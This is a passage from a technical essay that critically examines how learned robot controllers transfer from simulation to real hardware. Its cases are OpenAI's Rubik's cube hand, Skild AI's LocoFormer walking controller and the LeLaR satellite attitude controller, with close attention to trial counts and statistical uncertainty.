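The fairest comparison is between the newly trained manual policy and the large automatic one, because both used the same network, computing power and training time (about two weeks). The manual policy did slightly better in simulation, with 42.5 successes to 40.5, but the automatic policy did five times better on the robot. The simulated test used ranges very similar to those the manual policy had trained on, so a high score there didn't show that the policy would work on the robot.

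Ten trials are enough to establish the gap of 10.6 successes, which is 2.8 times its standard error. Ten trials are too few to separate the large policy from the XL one, and they leave the best result quite uncertain. A 95% interval around the XXL policy's mean of 32.0 runs from about 17 to 47. Its ten trials scored 50, 50, 50, 50, 43, 41, 13, 12, 6 and 5, so the hand either did very well or failed fairly early. Akkaya and colleagues write that this policy "significantly" beat the 2018 result of 18.8, but chance alone would produce a gap that large more than one time in ten.

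The small, medium and large policies are snapshots of a single training run, and the XL and XXL policies trained for longer and with more computing power. Broader randomization therefore always came with more training, except in the comparison with the manual policy. Even in that comparison, the team tested only one training run of each kind, and another run might have transferred better or worse. More real trials of the same policies would not resolve either uncertainty.

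### The old policy on the changed hand

The team reran the exact policy that had averaged 18.8 successes in 2018 in the 2019 laboratory, where it averaged 4.0 (second row of the table). The ten trials had 17, 10, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0 successes. The drop is 2.6 times its standard error, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

The weights were the same, but the engineers had changed the hand since 2018. They had covered more of the fingertips with rubber, moved cables inside the hand, fitted a larger pulley in the wrist, upgraded the parts that keep the tendons tight and reset the motors' torque limits. They had also built a larger cage. Most of these changes were meant to make the hand grip better or break less often. Akkaya and colleagues presume that the changes caused the drop, though nobody tested which ones mattered.

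Retraining in the updated simulator with the old ranges did not help. The team trained the manual policy this way, and it averaged 2.7. In 2018, the team had adjusted the simulator and the ranges by hand to suit the hardware, but this time it had not. The 18.8 therefore measured the policy's performance on one particular hand in its condition at the time. The policy had a memory and could adapt during a trial, but this did not make up for the changes to the hand since 2018.

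The re-run also weakens an earlier result. In 2018, a policy without memory averaged 4.7 on the real hand, compared with 18.8 for one with memory, and Andrychowicz and colleagues took this as a sign that memory helps. But they collected those results at different times, and they mention that repairs often changed the robot. The re-run shows that a change in the robot alone can cause a drop of that size. Their comparison of policies with and without randomization is more reliable, because they alternated between the policies on the same hand over the same period.

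### Testing whether the policy learns during a trial

The better evidence for inner learning comes from simulation, where the team could change one thing at a time. They ran 10,000 trials in which the hand only had to flip the cube, which means turning the whole cube to bring another face to the top. The first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average, and later ones took about 4. The team averaged the times only over trials that reached all 50 flips, to make sure that the average didn't fall just because trials in harder simulated worlds ended early.

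After the 10th and the 30th flip, they interfered in one of three ways.

- They erased the policy's memory and left everything else alone. The next flip took longer, and then the times fell again. Since the weights and the world had stayed the same, the lost time must have come from the lost memory. The hand hardly ever dropped the cube after a reset, probably because it already had a good grip.
- They left the memory alone and drew new values for the physical parameters. Flips again became slower and then recovered, but this time the hand also dropped the cube more often. The team suspects that it was still making movements suited to the old world.
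- They disabled a random joint. The failure rate jumped and then gradually declined. It never fell as low as in trials where the joint had been disabled from the start.

The last result has two possible explanations, and the team could not decide between them. The policy's memory may have become too settled to change, as happened to the Bayesian learner in the previous section after 1,000 steps on a firm floor. Or the policy may have had less time to adapt to the disabled joint. Even with a joint disabled from the start, it kept improving over all 50 flips but never performed as well as it did with an intact hand.

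Of these changes, only the disabled joint was an unseen situation. The new physical values came from the training ranges, whereas the list of randomizations included no disabled joints. It is encouraging that the policy adapted at all, though a joint frozen in simulation is a much simpler fault than a torn tendon.

The team also trained a small separate network to predict the cube's properties from the policy's memory alone. Within a few seconds, it could predict whether the cube was larger or smaller than average with more than 80% accuracy. For the cube's mass, it did little better than guessing. Size probably matters more than mass for turning a face. In the block task, policies with broader training stored more about size. After 4.8 seconds, the accuracy was 68% for the small automatic policy and 83% for the XL one. The policy loses this information when a trial ends (the section on LocoFormer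 describes a controller whose memory spans several trials).

### Gloves, a giraffe and the success rates

OpenAI tested the real hand with disturbances that were not in the training. The team put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together, covered the hand with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. In each case the hand still completed several flips and face rotations, "though not at peak performance", according to OpenAI. Nobody counted successes or failures, so the videos show that the hand could continue, but not how often it did.

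Some of these disturbances also resembled conditions from training, which had varied friction widely and pushed the cube around with random forces. Although the simulation never included a giraffe, many of the simulated worlds contained something with roughly the same effect.

To measure performance on the cube itself, the team gave each policy ten trials, always with the same sequence of moves. The hand started with a solved cube and had to scramble it, which is as hard as solving it by the reverse sequence. The full sequence had 43 steps, with 26 face rotations and 17 flips. Half of it, or 22 steps, corresponds to a cube that 15 rotations can solve.

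| Policy | Source of the face angles | Mean steps | Half sequence | Full sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual ranges | sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic, two weeks | sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic, XL | sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Automatic, XXL | sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Automatic, XXL | cameras | 12.8 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

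These rates are very rough. Six successes in ten trials are consistent with a true success rate from 26% to 88%, and two in ten with a rate from 3% to 56%. Two of the six half-sequence successes ended at exactly 22 steps, and another trial ended at 42, one step short of the full sequence.

Single steps can be fairly reliable even when the success rate on a long task is low. If all 43 steps were equally likely to succeed, a 20% success rate for the whole sequence would mean about 96% per step. Raising that to 99% would bring the full sequence to 65%. In practice, the hand was more likely to drop the cube at the beginning, before the policy had adapted. It also seemed to drop the cube more often after struggling with one rotation for a while. The team guessed that by then the memory no longer held what the policy needed for a flip, because the cube had barely moved for several seconds.

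### The dispute over the word "solving"

The announcement drew criticism within days, mainly from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. In The Gradient's *An Epidemic of AI Misinformation*, he objected that many readers wrongly thought the network had learned to solve the puzzle. A conventional program, Kociemba's algorithm, worked out which faces to turn, and the network only moved the fingers. Marcus also pointed to the Bluetooth sensors inside the cube and the 20% success rate on full scrambles. *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community* (Wiltz, 2019) reports that he called the work impressive "but mischaracterized" and complained that the skill didn't carry over to other objects. The Next Web's *Why a robot that can solve Rubik's Cube one-handed* reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, spoke of "bad faith criticism".

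OpenAI was open about the solver. Its post names Kociemba's algorithm and gives both success rates, and the paper states that the problem was sensing and control. But Marcus was right that the headline misled people. The Washington Post had to print a correction, and even Wiltz's article about the dispute claims that OpenAI had taught an AI "the rules and methods of solving a cube". Liang and Kurenkov's *OpenAI's dexterous robotic hand* describes the hand as trained to "manipulate" a cube, which is more accurate.

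The complaint about the sensors was stronger. OpenAI's post gives the success rates of 60% and 20% without mentioning that they came from the cube with sensors. With cameras alone, the rates were 20% and zero. When Marcus wrote on Twitter that the rate without sensors was zero for full scrambles, OpenAI's head of robotics, Wojciech Zaremba, answered "Not true Gary". The paper's table supports Marcus, although ten failures in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate of up to 31%.

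Marcus was also right about other objects. The team trained separate policies for the block and the cube. In 2018, they had to train the block policy further before it could handle an eight-sided prism, and they never got more than a few rotations in a row with a ball.

Broad randomization reduced the need for an accurate simulator, but a better simulator still helped a great deal. In a test on a simplified cube, the team's improved model of the hand raised the average number of face rotations from 4.8 to 14.3. The post's claim that automatic randomization "frees us from having an accurate model of the real world" was therefore too strong.

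### Dexterous hands in 2025 and 2026

In *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*, Pei (2026) calls reinforcement learning in simulation the "workhorse" for turning objects within the hand, and considers the skill mature in the laboratory but in little direct demand from industry. Some later policies handle a much wider range of objects than OpenAI's did. One, trained only on simulated cylinders, rotates dozens of real objects using only readings from the hand's joints.

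Touch has improved more slowly. OpenAI's team ignored the hand's touch sensors because they were too difficult to simulate. Pei describes newer policies that rotate objects without vision, using simple contact signals from across the hand. Another policy Pei describes, which grasps objects by touch alone, succeeded in only 27% of real attempts. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) reports that training in simulation has led to widespread industrial use of walking robots but not of robot hands, and attributes the difference to touch sensors and inaccurate models of the motors.

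Many laboratories now use cheaper hands, such as the LEAP Hand, instead of the Shadow Hand, which costs more than $100,000. Results with these hands can be modest. In *MuJoCo Playground* (2025), a LEAP Hand trained with domain randomization sometimes stalled because the cube got wedged between the fingers and the palm. *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026) reports an average of 2.0 successes before the cube fell for a policy trained only on the LEAP Hand, and 1.1 for one trained on several different hands. Each average comes from ten trials, which are too few to tell the two policies apart, and neither is directly comparable with OpenAI's figures because the hardware and task setup differ. The Rubik's cube is still a research problem for learned hand control, and *FINGR* (2026) returns to it on real hardware.

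Testing methods have changed less than the robot hands themselves. Pei finds that papers in this field typically report 10 to 20 real trials per condition, without confidence intervals. Pei proposes that each result come with a record of the controller, sensor calibration and any repairs.

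## LocoFormer: one walking controller for robots it was never trained on

OpenAI's policy controlled a single hand, and it lost what it had inferred about the cube when a trial ended. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025), from the robotics company Skild AI, trained one network to control two-legged, four-legged and wheeled robots. The network isn't told which robot it is controlling, and it keeps its memory after a fall. Its weights stay frozen after training, so any adjustment to a new robot is inner learning.

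### A generator of robot bodies

Skild AI trained the network on about 100,000 robots generated by a program. They include bipeds, quadrupeds and wheeled versions of both, and follow the common design principles of legged robots without copying any commercial model. The program varies the joints in each leg and their order. It also draws masses, joint limits and controller gains (which determine how hard a motor pushes towards its target angle) from much wider ranges than usual.

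The robots have different numbers of motors, so LocoFormer uses a common list of joints that covers most current legged robots. At each step, the network outputs a target angle for every joint on the list, and each robot uses only the angles for joints it has. The reward is higher when the robot follows the commanded speed and stays upright, and lower when it uses high torque or moves its joints abruptly.

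Some other controllers that work on many robots take a description of the robot's body as input. Liu and colleagues avoided this because the description requires careful measurement and becomes wrong as the robot wears.

### Several trials with one memory

A LocoFormer episode contains several trials with the same robot. If the robot falls, the simulator sets it back on its feet and starts the next trial, and the network keeps its memory. The memory is empty only at the start of a new episode. The idea goes back to RL², and training maximizes the expected reward over the whole episode:

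$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_1+\gamma^{n_1}R_2+\gamma^{n_1+n_2}R_3+\dots+\gamma^{n_1+\dots+n_{k-1}}R_k\right]$$

Here $k$ is the number of trials, $n_i$ is the number of steps in trial $i$, and $R_i$ is the reward earned in that trial, discounted from its start. The average is over the generated robots.

Under this objective, a fall in the first trial can increase the total reward if it reveals something that improves later trials, whereas it would only reduce the reward if every trial counted separately. The size of the possible benefit depends on $\gamma$. At 50 steps per second, a reward ten seconds away keeps 61% of its weight when $\gamma$ is 0.999, but less than 1% when $\gamma$ is 0.99. With the lower value, training would give almost no credit for giving up reward now to walk better ten seconds later.

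The team set a time budget for practice instead of a number of trials. The program draws a random amount of time, which can be zero, and the robot runs as many trials as fit, followed by a final trial. The team started with short trials and little practice time, then lengthened both to prepare the network for real robots.

### How far back the memory reaches

A standard transformer's computation grows with the square of the length of the history it processes, which is a problem for a controller that acts 50 times a second. LocoFormer therefore uses a variant called Transformer-XL, which splits the history into segments of 128 steps, or about 2.6 seconds.

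Each layer of the network uses the current segment and the stored results from the previous one. Those results already contain information from the segment before that, so each additional layer lets the network use information from one segment further back. With six layers and 128-step segments, the limit is $(6+1)\times128=896$ steps, or about 18 seconds.

On a physical robot, the program stores results for only the latest 255 steps, about five seconds. Older steps affect the next action only through results that the network computed from them earlier. The design therefore allows a memory of at most 18 seconds in training, and a detail from 15 seconds ago may have only a weak effect.

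### Ten commercial robots in simulation

The main test used simulated copies of ten real robots that were not in the training set: five bipeds, three quadrupeds and two wheeled robots. Each robot ran in 1,000 environments with rough ground and wide randomization. The score was the average progress towards a randomly placed goal, from 0 to 1. TRON1, a biped without ankle joints, was the hardest for LocoFormer at first.

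| Controller | Average over ten robots | TRON1 |
|---|---|---|
| LocoFormer, at once | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| LocoFormer, after five seconds of adaptation | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Recurrent network, same training | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Transformer with a body description but only 64 steps of memory | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Separate controllers trained on each target robot | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Five seconds of practice halved the gap between LocoFormer's score and a perfect score, and TRON1 alone accounted for about two fifths of that gain. Each average covers 10,000 environments, so a difference of 0.02 is too large to be chance variation between them. The first-row scores also include adaptation, because the network can adjust during the scored trial.

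It is less clear how much of the result is due to long memory. The recurrent network scored only 0.37, but that may reflect how hard such networks are to train directly by reinforcement learning. RAPTOR's much smaller recurrent network coped with very different drones after learning by copying teachers. The transformer with 64 steps (1.3 seconds) of memory is a more useful comparison. It had information that LocoFormer lacked and still did worse, which suggests that its memory was too short. A transformer with short memory and no description would have been a more direct test.

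Liu and colleagues also tested generated robots with the randomization ranges doubled. If the simulator draws a parameter evenly from a range twice as wide around the same centre, half of its values still fall inside the old range, so with ten parameters only about one robot in a thousand is inside the old range on all ten. Nearly every robot in such a test is therefore outside the training distribution in some respect, as the oily floor was. The team ran 50,000 episodes for each amount of practice time and measured how long the robots stayed up in a six-second trial. All four body types stayed up longer with more practice.

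This is the best evidence that LocoFormer's inner learning works beyond its training ranges. But doubling a range only makes a robot heavier or a motor weaker than in training; it doesn't add a new kind of physics. Survival is also a lenient measure, since a robot that stands still survives.

To see what the network computes as it adapts, the team recorded the average output of its second layer in 4,096 runs with four humanoids. The outputs were similar during the first second but formed a separate cluster for each humanoid by the fifth second. Liu and colleagues conclude that the network builds a stable internal model of each body. The clusters are consistent with that, but they could also form because different bodies move differently after a few seconds and so produce different sensor readings. The experiment on OpenAI's hand, where erasing the memory slowed the next flip, tested more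 directly whether the memory matters.

### What the physical robots did

The team then ran the network on four Unitree robots: the humanoids G1 and H1, the quadruped Go2, and the wheeled Go2-W. The network made all four walk without retraining. The team also tested these robots with the changes in the following table.

| Change | What the robot did | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| A knee of the Go2 locked | Tipped forwards, shifted its weight back and walked on three legs | 2–3 seconds |
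| Wheels of the Go2-W locked, then released | Switched to walking, then back to rolling | none given |
| Extra weight attached | Adjusted its gait | none given |
| Stilts attached to the legs | Took a few unsteady steps, then walked | none given |
| Lower legs cut off | Stepped in place, then walked with large swings of the thighs | 7–8 seconds |
| Quadruped started upright on its rear legs | Fell at first, then walked on the third trial | third trial |

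Liu and colleagues give no number of attempts or success rates for these demonstrations, so the videos show that the network can adapt to a locked knee but not how often it does. The times are also rough. For the shortened legs, the text gives 7–8 seconds but a figure caption gives "tens of seconds". The locked knee and wheels were software faults. The program held the knee motor at a fixed angle, whereas a broken gear might slip or jam unpredictably.

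The last row shows why multi-trial memory is useful. Skild AI's *The case for an omni-bodied robot brain* (2025) explains that the upright quadruped had only a small knob to stand on at the end of each leg, so it fell before the network could identify the body it was controlling. The team gave the network the record of the failed trial at the start of the next one. The same post reports that, with a controller trained for a single robot, the robot flipped over when its lower legs were cut off, but the post again gives no counts.

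The *LocoFormer* (2025) project page lists a few failures. On some difficult bodies, the network does not adapt fast enough to a sudden disturbance. According to the page, this is partly because a robot's shape and properties such as its centre of mass never changed within a training episode. The earlier two-floor calculation predicts this kind of delay.

### What "unseen" covers

None of the ten simulated robots was used in training, but all ten belong to body types that the generator produces. Some of their details fall slightly outside its range. The Berkeley Humanoid has two angled hip joints, while generated bipeds have at most one, and the G1 has joint axes offset in a direction that the generator never varied. On the first attempt, LocoFormer scored 0.98 on the Berkeley Humanoid and 0.96 on the G1. Most of this test therefore resembles the new urns from the earlier section, which lay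 between the old ones.

The physical demonstrations went further beyond the training conditions, since the generator makes no three-legged robots and the stilts gave a ratio of leg to body length far above any in training. But a Go2 with a locked knee still has eleven working motors and three good legs. Training may have contained bodies on which similar movements worked, much as the walking robot learned to stop from the added floor. Liu and colleagues write that their model can control "any kind of robot body", but they report no evidence that it can control a six-legged robot or one that crawls.

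In a separate study, *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion*, Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested how much the number of training bodies matters. They generated 1,012 humanoids, quadrupeds and six-legged robots and kept a fifth of them for testing. They trained an expert controller for each of the rest, then trained one network to imitate the experts. Going from 5% to 100% of the training bodies could double the reward on the test robots. The gains levelled off at around 100 bodies for quadrupeds and six-legged robots, while humanoids kept improving. Collecting more data from the same few bodies soon stopped helping.

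The levelling off was measured on test robots from the same generator as the training robots, so it doesn't show that training on 100 quadrupeds is enough to handle stilts or missing limbs. Ai and colleagues tested only on flat ground, and their network receives a description of the robot's body. On hardware, the network controlled a Go2 on grass and gravel, including with one rear knee restricted to 20% of its normal range. It worked less well on the H1 humanoid.

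Bohlinger and Peters (2025), in *Multi-Embodiment Locomotion at Scale with extreme Embodiment Randomization*, generated up to 10 million variations of 50 real robot designs. They also changed the body during episodes, about every ten seconds at the highest difficulty, which is the kind of practice LocoFormer lacked. But their network receives information about each new body, so it doesn't have to detect the change. When they left one robot out of training at a time, the network controlled two real quadrupeds well, but a real Booster T1 humanoid regularly fell when turning or walking backwards. The H1 was too unstable to try until they included it in training.

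Skild AI trained LocoFormer on 100,000 generated robots, which took 500 times as much computing as training a controller for one robot. That is little computing per robot, but nobody needs a controller for most of them. LocoFormer saves computing only for someone who would otherwise train more than 500 separate controllers. For anyone with fewer robots, the reason to use it is its ability to adapt.

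### Counted trials from 2026

Two later projects by other groups counted successes on real robots under similar changes, though neither used Skild AI's network. *PolyMorph* (Oh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trained one policy for robots with two, three or four legs and gave it each robot's design file. The team then tested two real quadrupeds on a 50-metre outdoor route with slopes and steps, and counted a trial as a success only if the robot finished without a fall, an emergency stop or human help.

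The robots succeeded in all 20 trials on four legs, all 20 on three legs and 9 of 10 on two. With a three-legged arrangement not used in training, they succeeded in 7 of 10 trials, which is compatible with a true success rate between 35% and 93%. In the failures, a swinging foot caught on branches or raised edges. Oh and colleagues conclude that their policy is reliable only within the range of bodies used in training.

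*Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Li, Ai and colleagues, 2026) instead uses two networks to adapt. One estimates the robot's joint limits and body mass from the last 0.4 seconds of data, and the other uses those estimates to control the robot's walking. The system's success rates on a real Go2 were as follows.

| Change | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|
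| Front right leg limited to 10% of its range | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Front right leg limited to 30% of its range | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 2.5 kg load | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 5 kg load | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Adaptation helped in every row. But the robot still failed at least half the time at the harder settings, although Li and colleagues describe it as walking stably with a locked leg and a 5 kg load. The 5 kg load was also well within the training range, which went up to 7 kg. These failure rates are a reason for caution about LocoFormer's videos of similar changes, which have no failure counts.

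In simulation, they also compared their method with a policy that turns history directly into actions, an approach for which they cite LocoFormer. That policy generally did worse than explicit estimation. But as they describe it, the policy receives the same short history as their method, without LocoFormer's long memory or its training on 100,000 bodies, so this isn't a fair test of Skild AI's system.

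The amount of memory a robot needs seems to depend on how many possibilities it has to tell apart. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) trained a controller for joint faults on one known quadruped. Adding a single past observation helped most, and adding older ones helped little. If engineers know the robot and can list its likely faults, a fraction of a second of memory may be enough. LocoFormer probably needs more because it has to identify the whole body first.

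Other groups have applied the approach to robot hands, as in *DexFormer* (2026), and Skild AI has moved on to handling objects. In August 2026, Skild AI's *Introducing S1* presented a network with frozen weights that receives one video of a task and then performs the task for up to ten minutes. On the company's internal tests with unseen tasks, it completed 66% of the steps, compared with 9% for a similar network that received instructions in words. People stepped in after failures so that later steps could still be scored. The video shows the robot what to do, so these results are only weak evidence of how well a walking robot copes with a damaged leg.

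### The cost of learning from a fall

A fall in the simulator ends the trial and reduces the reward, but the next trial starts with an undamaged robot. Training therefore does little to discourage the network from learning by falling. Real falls can badly damage a large humanoid. In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026), an unprotected PM01 humanoid had cracked housings, damaged circuit boards and broken or jammed motors after one or two dynamic falls. Skild AI's upright quadruped, which is smaller and has less far to fall, needed two failed trials before it walked. A humanoid that learned at the same rate might be too damaged to attempt a third trial.

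Damage also undermines learning across trials. Multi-trial memory is useful because the body stays the same from one trial to the next. If the first fall bends a leg, the memory from before the fall no longer matches the body, and training included no such case.

Engineers can make falls less harmful. The PM01, fitted with soft protectors, fell more than thirty times in a row without visible damage. *SafeFall* (2025) trains a separate policy that turns the robot as it falls and extends an arm to absorb the impact. This reduced the peak contact force by 68% and the peak joint torque by 78%, compared with leaving the walking policy in control. A person or another program still has to get the robot back on its feet, and on another planet or in a collapsed building there may be nobody to do it.

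### Eighteen seconds of memory on a long mission

Slow wear is in one respect easier for LocoFormer than a sudden break. A motor that loses 20% of its strength over a year of continuous use loses only about a ten-millionth of its strength in any 18 seconds. The body is effectively constant over that time, as it was in every training episode, so the network only has to identify the body as it is now. A short memory also helps because old evidence drops out instead of accumulating as it did for the Bayesian learner on the firm floor.

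The same forgetting removes lessons that the robot still needs. After half a minute of steady walking, a fall has largely or entirely dropped out of memory. The network can still infer from its current steps that one knee is weak. But if the fall was the only evidence that the knee gives way in a sharp turn, the robot may take the next sharp turn the same way.

The network also has no record of how the motor performed last month, so it cannot detect a gradual decline or predict that the motor is about to fail. Heat causes the same problem over a shorter period. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a policy for rough ground that concentrated load and heat in certain joints, which prevented long runs. The team kept it for stairs and trained a second policy that ran cooler for flat ground. A network with an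 18-second memory could detect that a joint had already weakened from heat, but not that it had been warming steadily for an hour.

A separate program could keep the long record and pass a summary to the controller. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) supports this idea. A policy trained on worn joints did consistently worse than one that trained on the same wear and also received information about each joint's condition. On a real mission, the program would need a source for that information, such as regular test movements, and a wrong entry could cause the controller to make errors.

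Engineers can also lengthen the memory. *RoboTTT* (Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues, 2026) gave a two-armed robot a memory of 8,000 steps by letting a small part of the network change its weights during use. The robot completed a five-minute assembly task in two of ten trials, and none of the comparison systems completed it. At LocoFormer's 50 steps per second, 8,000 steps would cover 160 seconds, which is far too short to capture a year of wear.

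## The LeLaR controller on the InnoCube satellite

On 30 October 2025, a neural network trained in simulation turned the InnoCube satellite to a commanded direction and held it there. Universities in Würzburg and Berlin developed InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram box that has been in orbit since January 2025. The controller is called LeLaR, from the German for "learning attitude control", where attitude means the direction a spacecraft faces.

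On InnoCube, a learned network commanded the motors directly. The University of Würzburg announced the test as a world first, and Semafor's *AI controls satellite in orbit for first time* (2025) described it in equally broad terms. But *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY)* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) points out that NASA's Deep Space 1 probe had already carried a program that planned the spacecraft's turns. Conventional control rules then carried out those turns.

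### The task and the simulator

InnoCube turns with three reaction wheels, small flywheels set at right angles to one another. When a motor spins a wheel faster in one direction, the satellite turns slowly in the other. The satellite also has magnetorquers, electromagnets that push much more weakly against the Earth's magnetic field. In each test, the controller had to use the wheels to turn the satellite to a target orientation and hold it there.

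Djebko and colleagues built the simulator from design data, measurements of the components and the satellite's tracked orbit. They measured how the sensors drift with temperature by cooling a ground copy of the satellite in a vacuum chamber and recording its readings as it warmed up. They then made the simulated noise 20% larger than the measured noise.

The simulation drew new sensor errors, a new position in orbit and new moments of inertia for each episode. The moments of inertia, which describe how hard the satellite is to turn about each axis, varied by up to 15%. The range was generous, since the team's final estimate was within 2.5% of the original design values. The properties of the reaction wheels didn't vary, and the wheels later caused the largest differences between simulation and orbit.

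The reward was highest when the satellite was within about one degree of the target and nearly still. Approaching the target earned a smaller reward, and moving away from it brought a penalty. The first stage of training ran for 500 million simulated seconds, or about 16 years, with one decision per second.

Before launch, the team learned that the wheels become unreliable below about 350 revolutions per minute (rpm), so they trained a second network to keep the wheels near 500 rpm using the magnetorquers. The second network needs more than half an hour to do this, but at first the team could run tests only while the satellite passed over the ground station, for at most 12 minutes. So they flew the wheel network alone, and it did well enough that they kept using it alone. As a result, the wheels regularly ran at the speeds the second network was meant to avoid.

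### A fixed policy with a two-step input

LeLaR's policy has the form

$$a_t=\pi_\theta(s_t,\,s_{t-1},\,a_{t-1})$$

Here $s_t$ stands for the measurements at second $t$, which include the remaining attitude error, the satellite's rotation, the wheel speeds and the magnetic field. The action $a_t$ consists of three wheel commands. The network takes 39 numbers as input and has three hidden layers of 64 units each. Its weights $\theta$ stay fixed during flight.

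The LeLaR controller does not do the kind of inner learning that LocoFormer does. Its network can estimate how the satellite responded to the last command by comparing two consecutive readings, but it cannot carry that estimate forward. If a wheel has failed to respond to ten commands in a row, the network has evidence of only the latest failure. It can still recover without learning about the fault, because the attitude error remains and the network keeps sending commands until the error shrinks.

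Djebko and colleagues write that their agent can "adapt" to conditions it was not trained for. Their tests show that it tolerates some of these conditions, which is useful, but it does not learn from wheel faults, so its response to them will stay the same.

### What changed after launch

Between launch and the first test, the operators imposed much tighter limits than the network had trained with. They relaxed some of them soon afterwards.

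| Quantity | Original training | First test | Later tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum wheel speed (X, Y, Z axes) | 16,400 rpm each | 1,000, 1,000 and 500 rpm | 1,500, 1,500 and 700 rpm |
| Maximum wheel acceleration | 336 rpm per second | 50 rpm per second | 100 rpm per second |
| Maximum rotation of the satellite | none | 20° per second | 20° per second |

The test on 30 October used the original network, which had not been retrained for these limits. Whenever a command exceeded the limit, the software reduced it to the permitted value, so the wheels could accelerate at only about a seventh of the rate possible in training. The satellite was rotating slowly at the start and had to turn through about 149 degrees. It came within one degree of the target on every axis after 114 seconds and stayed there for the remaining 276 seconds of the recording.

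The network could make up for a weakened command by sending another one a second later. But it could not recover from exceeding the rotation limit of 20 degrees per second, because that shuts the controller off. The original training did not include this limit, so a long turn might have triggered a shutdown.

The team therefore trained the wheel network on the ground for another billion simulated seconds (about 32 years), with the new limits in the simulator. They added penalties for rotating faster than 10 degrees per second and for abrupt changes in the commands. They also started the episodes with the satellite already rotating at up to 5 degrees per second about each axis.

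The other change was that InnoCube could use only one of its two sets of magnetorquers. The satellite turned out to be more magnetic than expected, so the Earth's field kept twisting it. The team planned to counteract this magnetism with both sets, but that required a software update to run two control boards at once, and the team cancelled the update for safety reasons.

On the worst axis, one set can supply about 0.35 of the 0.46 ampere square metres needed, so roughly a quarter of the magnetism remains. The retraining had allowed for a compensation error of up to 25%, compared with 10% in the original training. That range just covered the new situation, although the team had widened it to allow for general uncertainty in orbit. The effect on a short turn was probably small anyway, because the wheels are far stronger than the magnetic disturbance.

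### What the wheels did in orbit

The reaction wheels misbehaved in three ways that the simulator did not include.

- **Ignored commands.** On 8 December, one wheel failed to respond for several seconds at low speed and then suddenly jumped. This happened twice in a row, and the satellite took 132 seconds to settle.
- **False speed readings.** On 15 December, the measured speed of a wheel jumped by about 185 rpm, while the satellite's attitude showed no matching change.
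- **Random start delays.** After the wheels were switched on, each could stay unresponsive for up to about 20 seconds. On 13 December, the three wheels started one after another while the satellite was already rotating at about 6 degrees per second. It still settled in 58 seconds.

The team could have used the flight data to add these faults to the simulator, but chose not to because they wanted to see whether the controller would cope without having trained on them. It did, but all three faults ended by themselves within seconds. A wheel that stopped permanently would be a much harder test, since InnoCube has only one wheel per axis.

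### Seven repeated manoeuvres

On 17 December, the retrained network performed seven manoeuvres, one every two minutes. The first was a turn of about 27 degrees from the satellite's current attitude to the target, and the others were turns of 120 degrees each. Djebko and colleagues counted a manoeuvre as settled once the error had stayed below one degree on every axis for 15 seconds. They also simulated the same manoeuvres and, on 15 December, ran a similar series with InnoCube's existing controller.

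| Manoeuvre | LeLaR in orbit | LeLaR in simulation | Existing controller in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 s | 14 s | did not settle |
| 2 | 92 s | 38 s | did not settle |
| 3 | 66 s | 38 s | 66 s |
| 4 | 44 s | 36 s | did not settle |
| 5 | 96 s | 38 s | 72 s |
| 6 | 74 s | 38 s | 74 s |
| 7 | 44 s | 36 s | did not settle |

LeLaR settled all seven times and its final accuracy transferred well from simulation, but settling took about twice as long on average. The times also varied much more in orbit, where the six identical turns took 44 to 96 seconds, compared with 36 to 38 seconds in simulation. The wheels' behaviour at low speed is a likely cause, since it had delayed settling on 8 December.

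The existing controller is a proportional-derivative (PD) controller, a standard design that uses a fixed formula. In simplified form, the torque it commands is

$$\tau=-k_p\,e-k_d\,\omega$$

where $e$ is the attitude error, $\omega$ is the rate of rotation, and $k_p$ and $k_d$ are constants chosen by an engineer. It reached the one-degree accuracy in three of seven manoeuvres. When the team relaxed the threshold to 1.8 degrees, it settled in all seven.

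Djebko and colleagues present these figures as a reference, not a contest. The PD controller flew unmodified, with constants that engineers had tuned by hand in simulation before LeLaR's training and independently of it. They had not aimed for high accuracy, because InnoCube's original mission only needed pointing to within 17 degrees for laser measurements and about 90 degrees for its navigation antennas. The one-degree threshold came from LeLaR's reward. The PD controller moved the satellite more smoothly than LeLaR did. With better constants it might match LeLaR, but nobody tested this.

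A second series tested a more varied set of six manoeuvres. LeLaR settled in all six, taking 52 to 124 seconds, while the PD controller settled in two. If the attempts are independent, thirteen successes in thirteen attempts are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 25%.

The accuracy figures are also limited because InnoCube calculated its attitude in these tests only by adding up gyroscope readings, without checking it against the Sun or stars. A steady gyroscope error of 0.02 degrees per second, which is typical of the simulated noise on one axis, would turn the satellite 2.4 degrees off target in two minutes while the recorded error stayed near zero. Djebko and colleagues call their figures conservative because they include sensor noise, but this kind of drift would not appear in them. The problem affects both controllers and concerns the satellite's sensors more than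 LeLaR. The tests therefore show that LeLaR could bring the measured attitude to the target, but not how close the true attitude came.

### The Safety Cage

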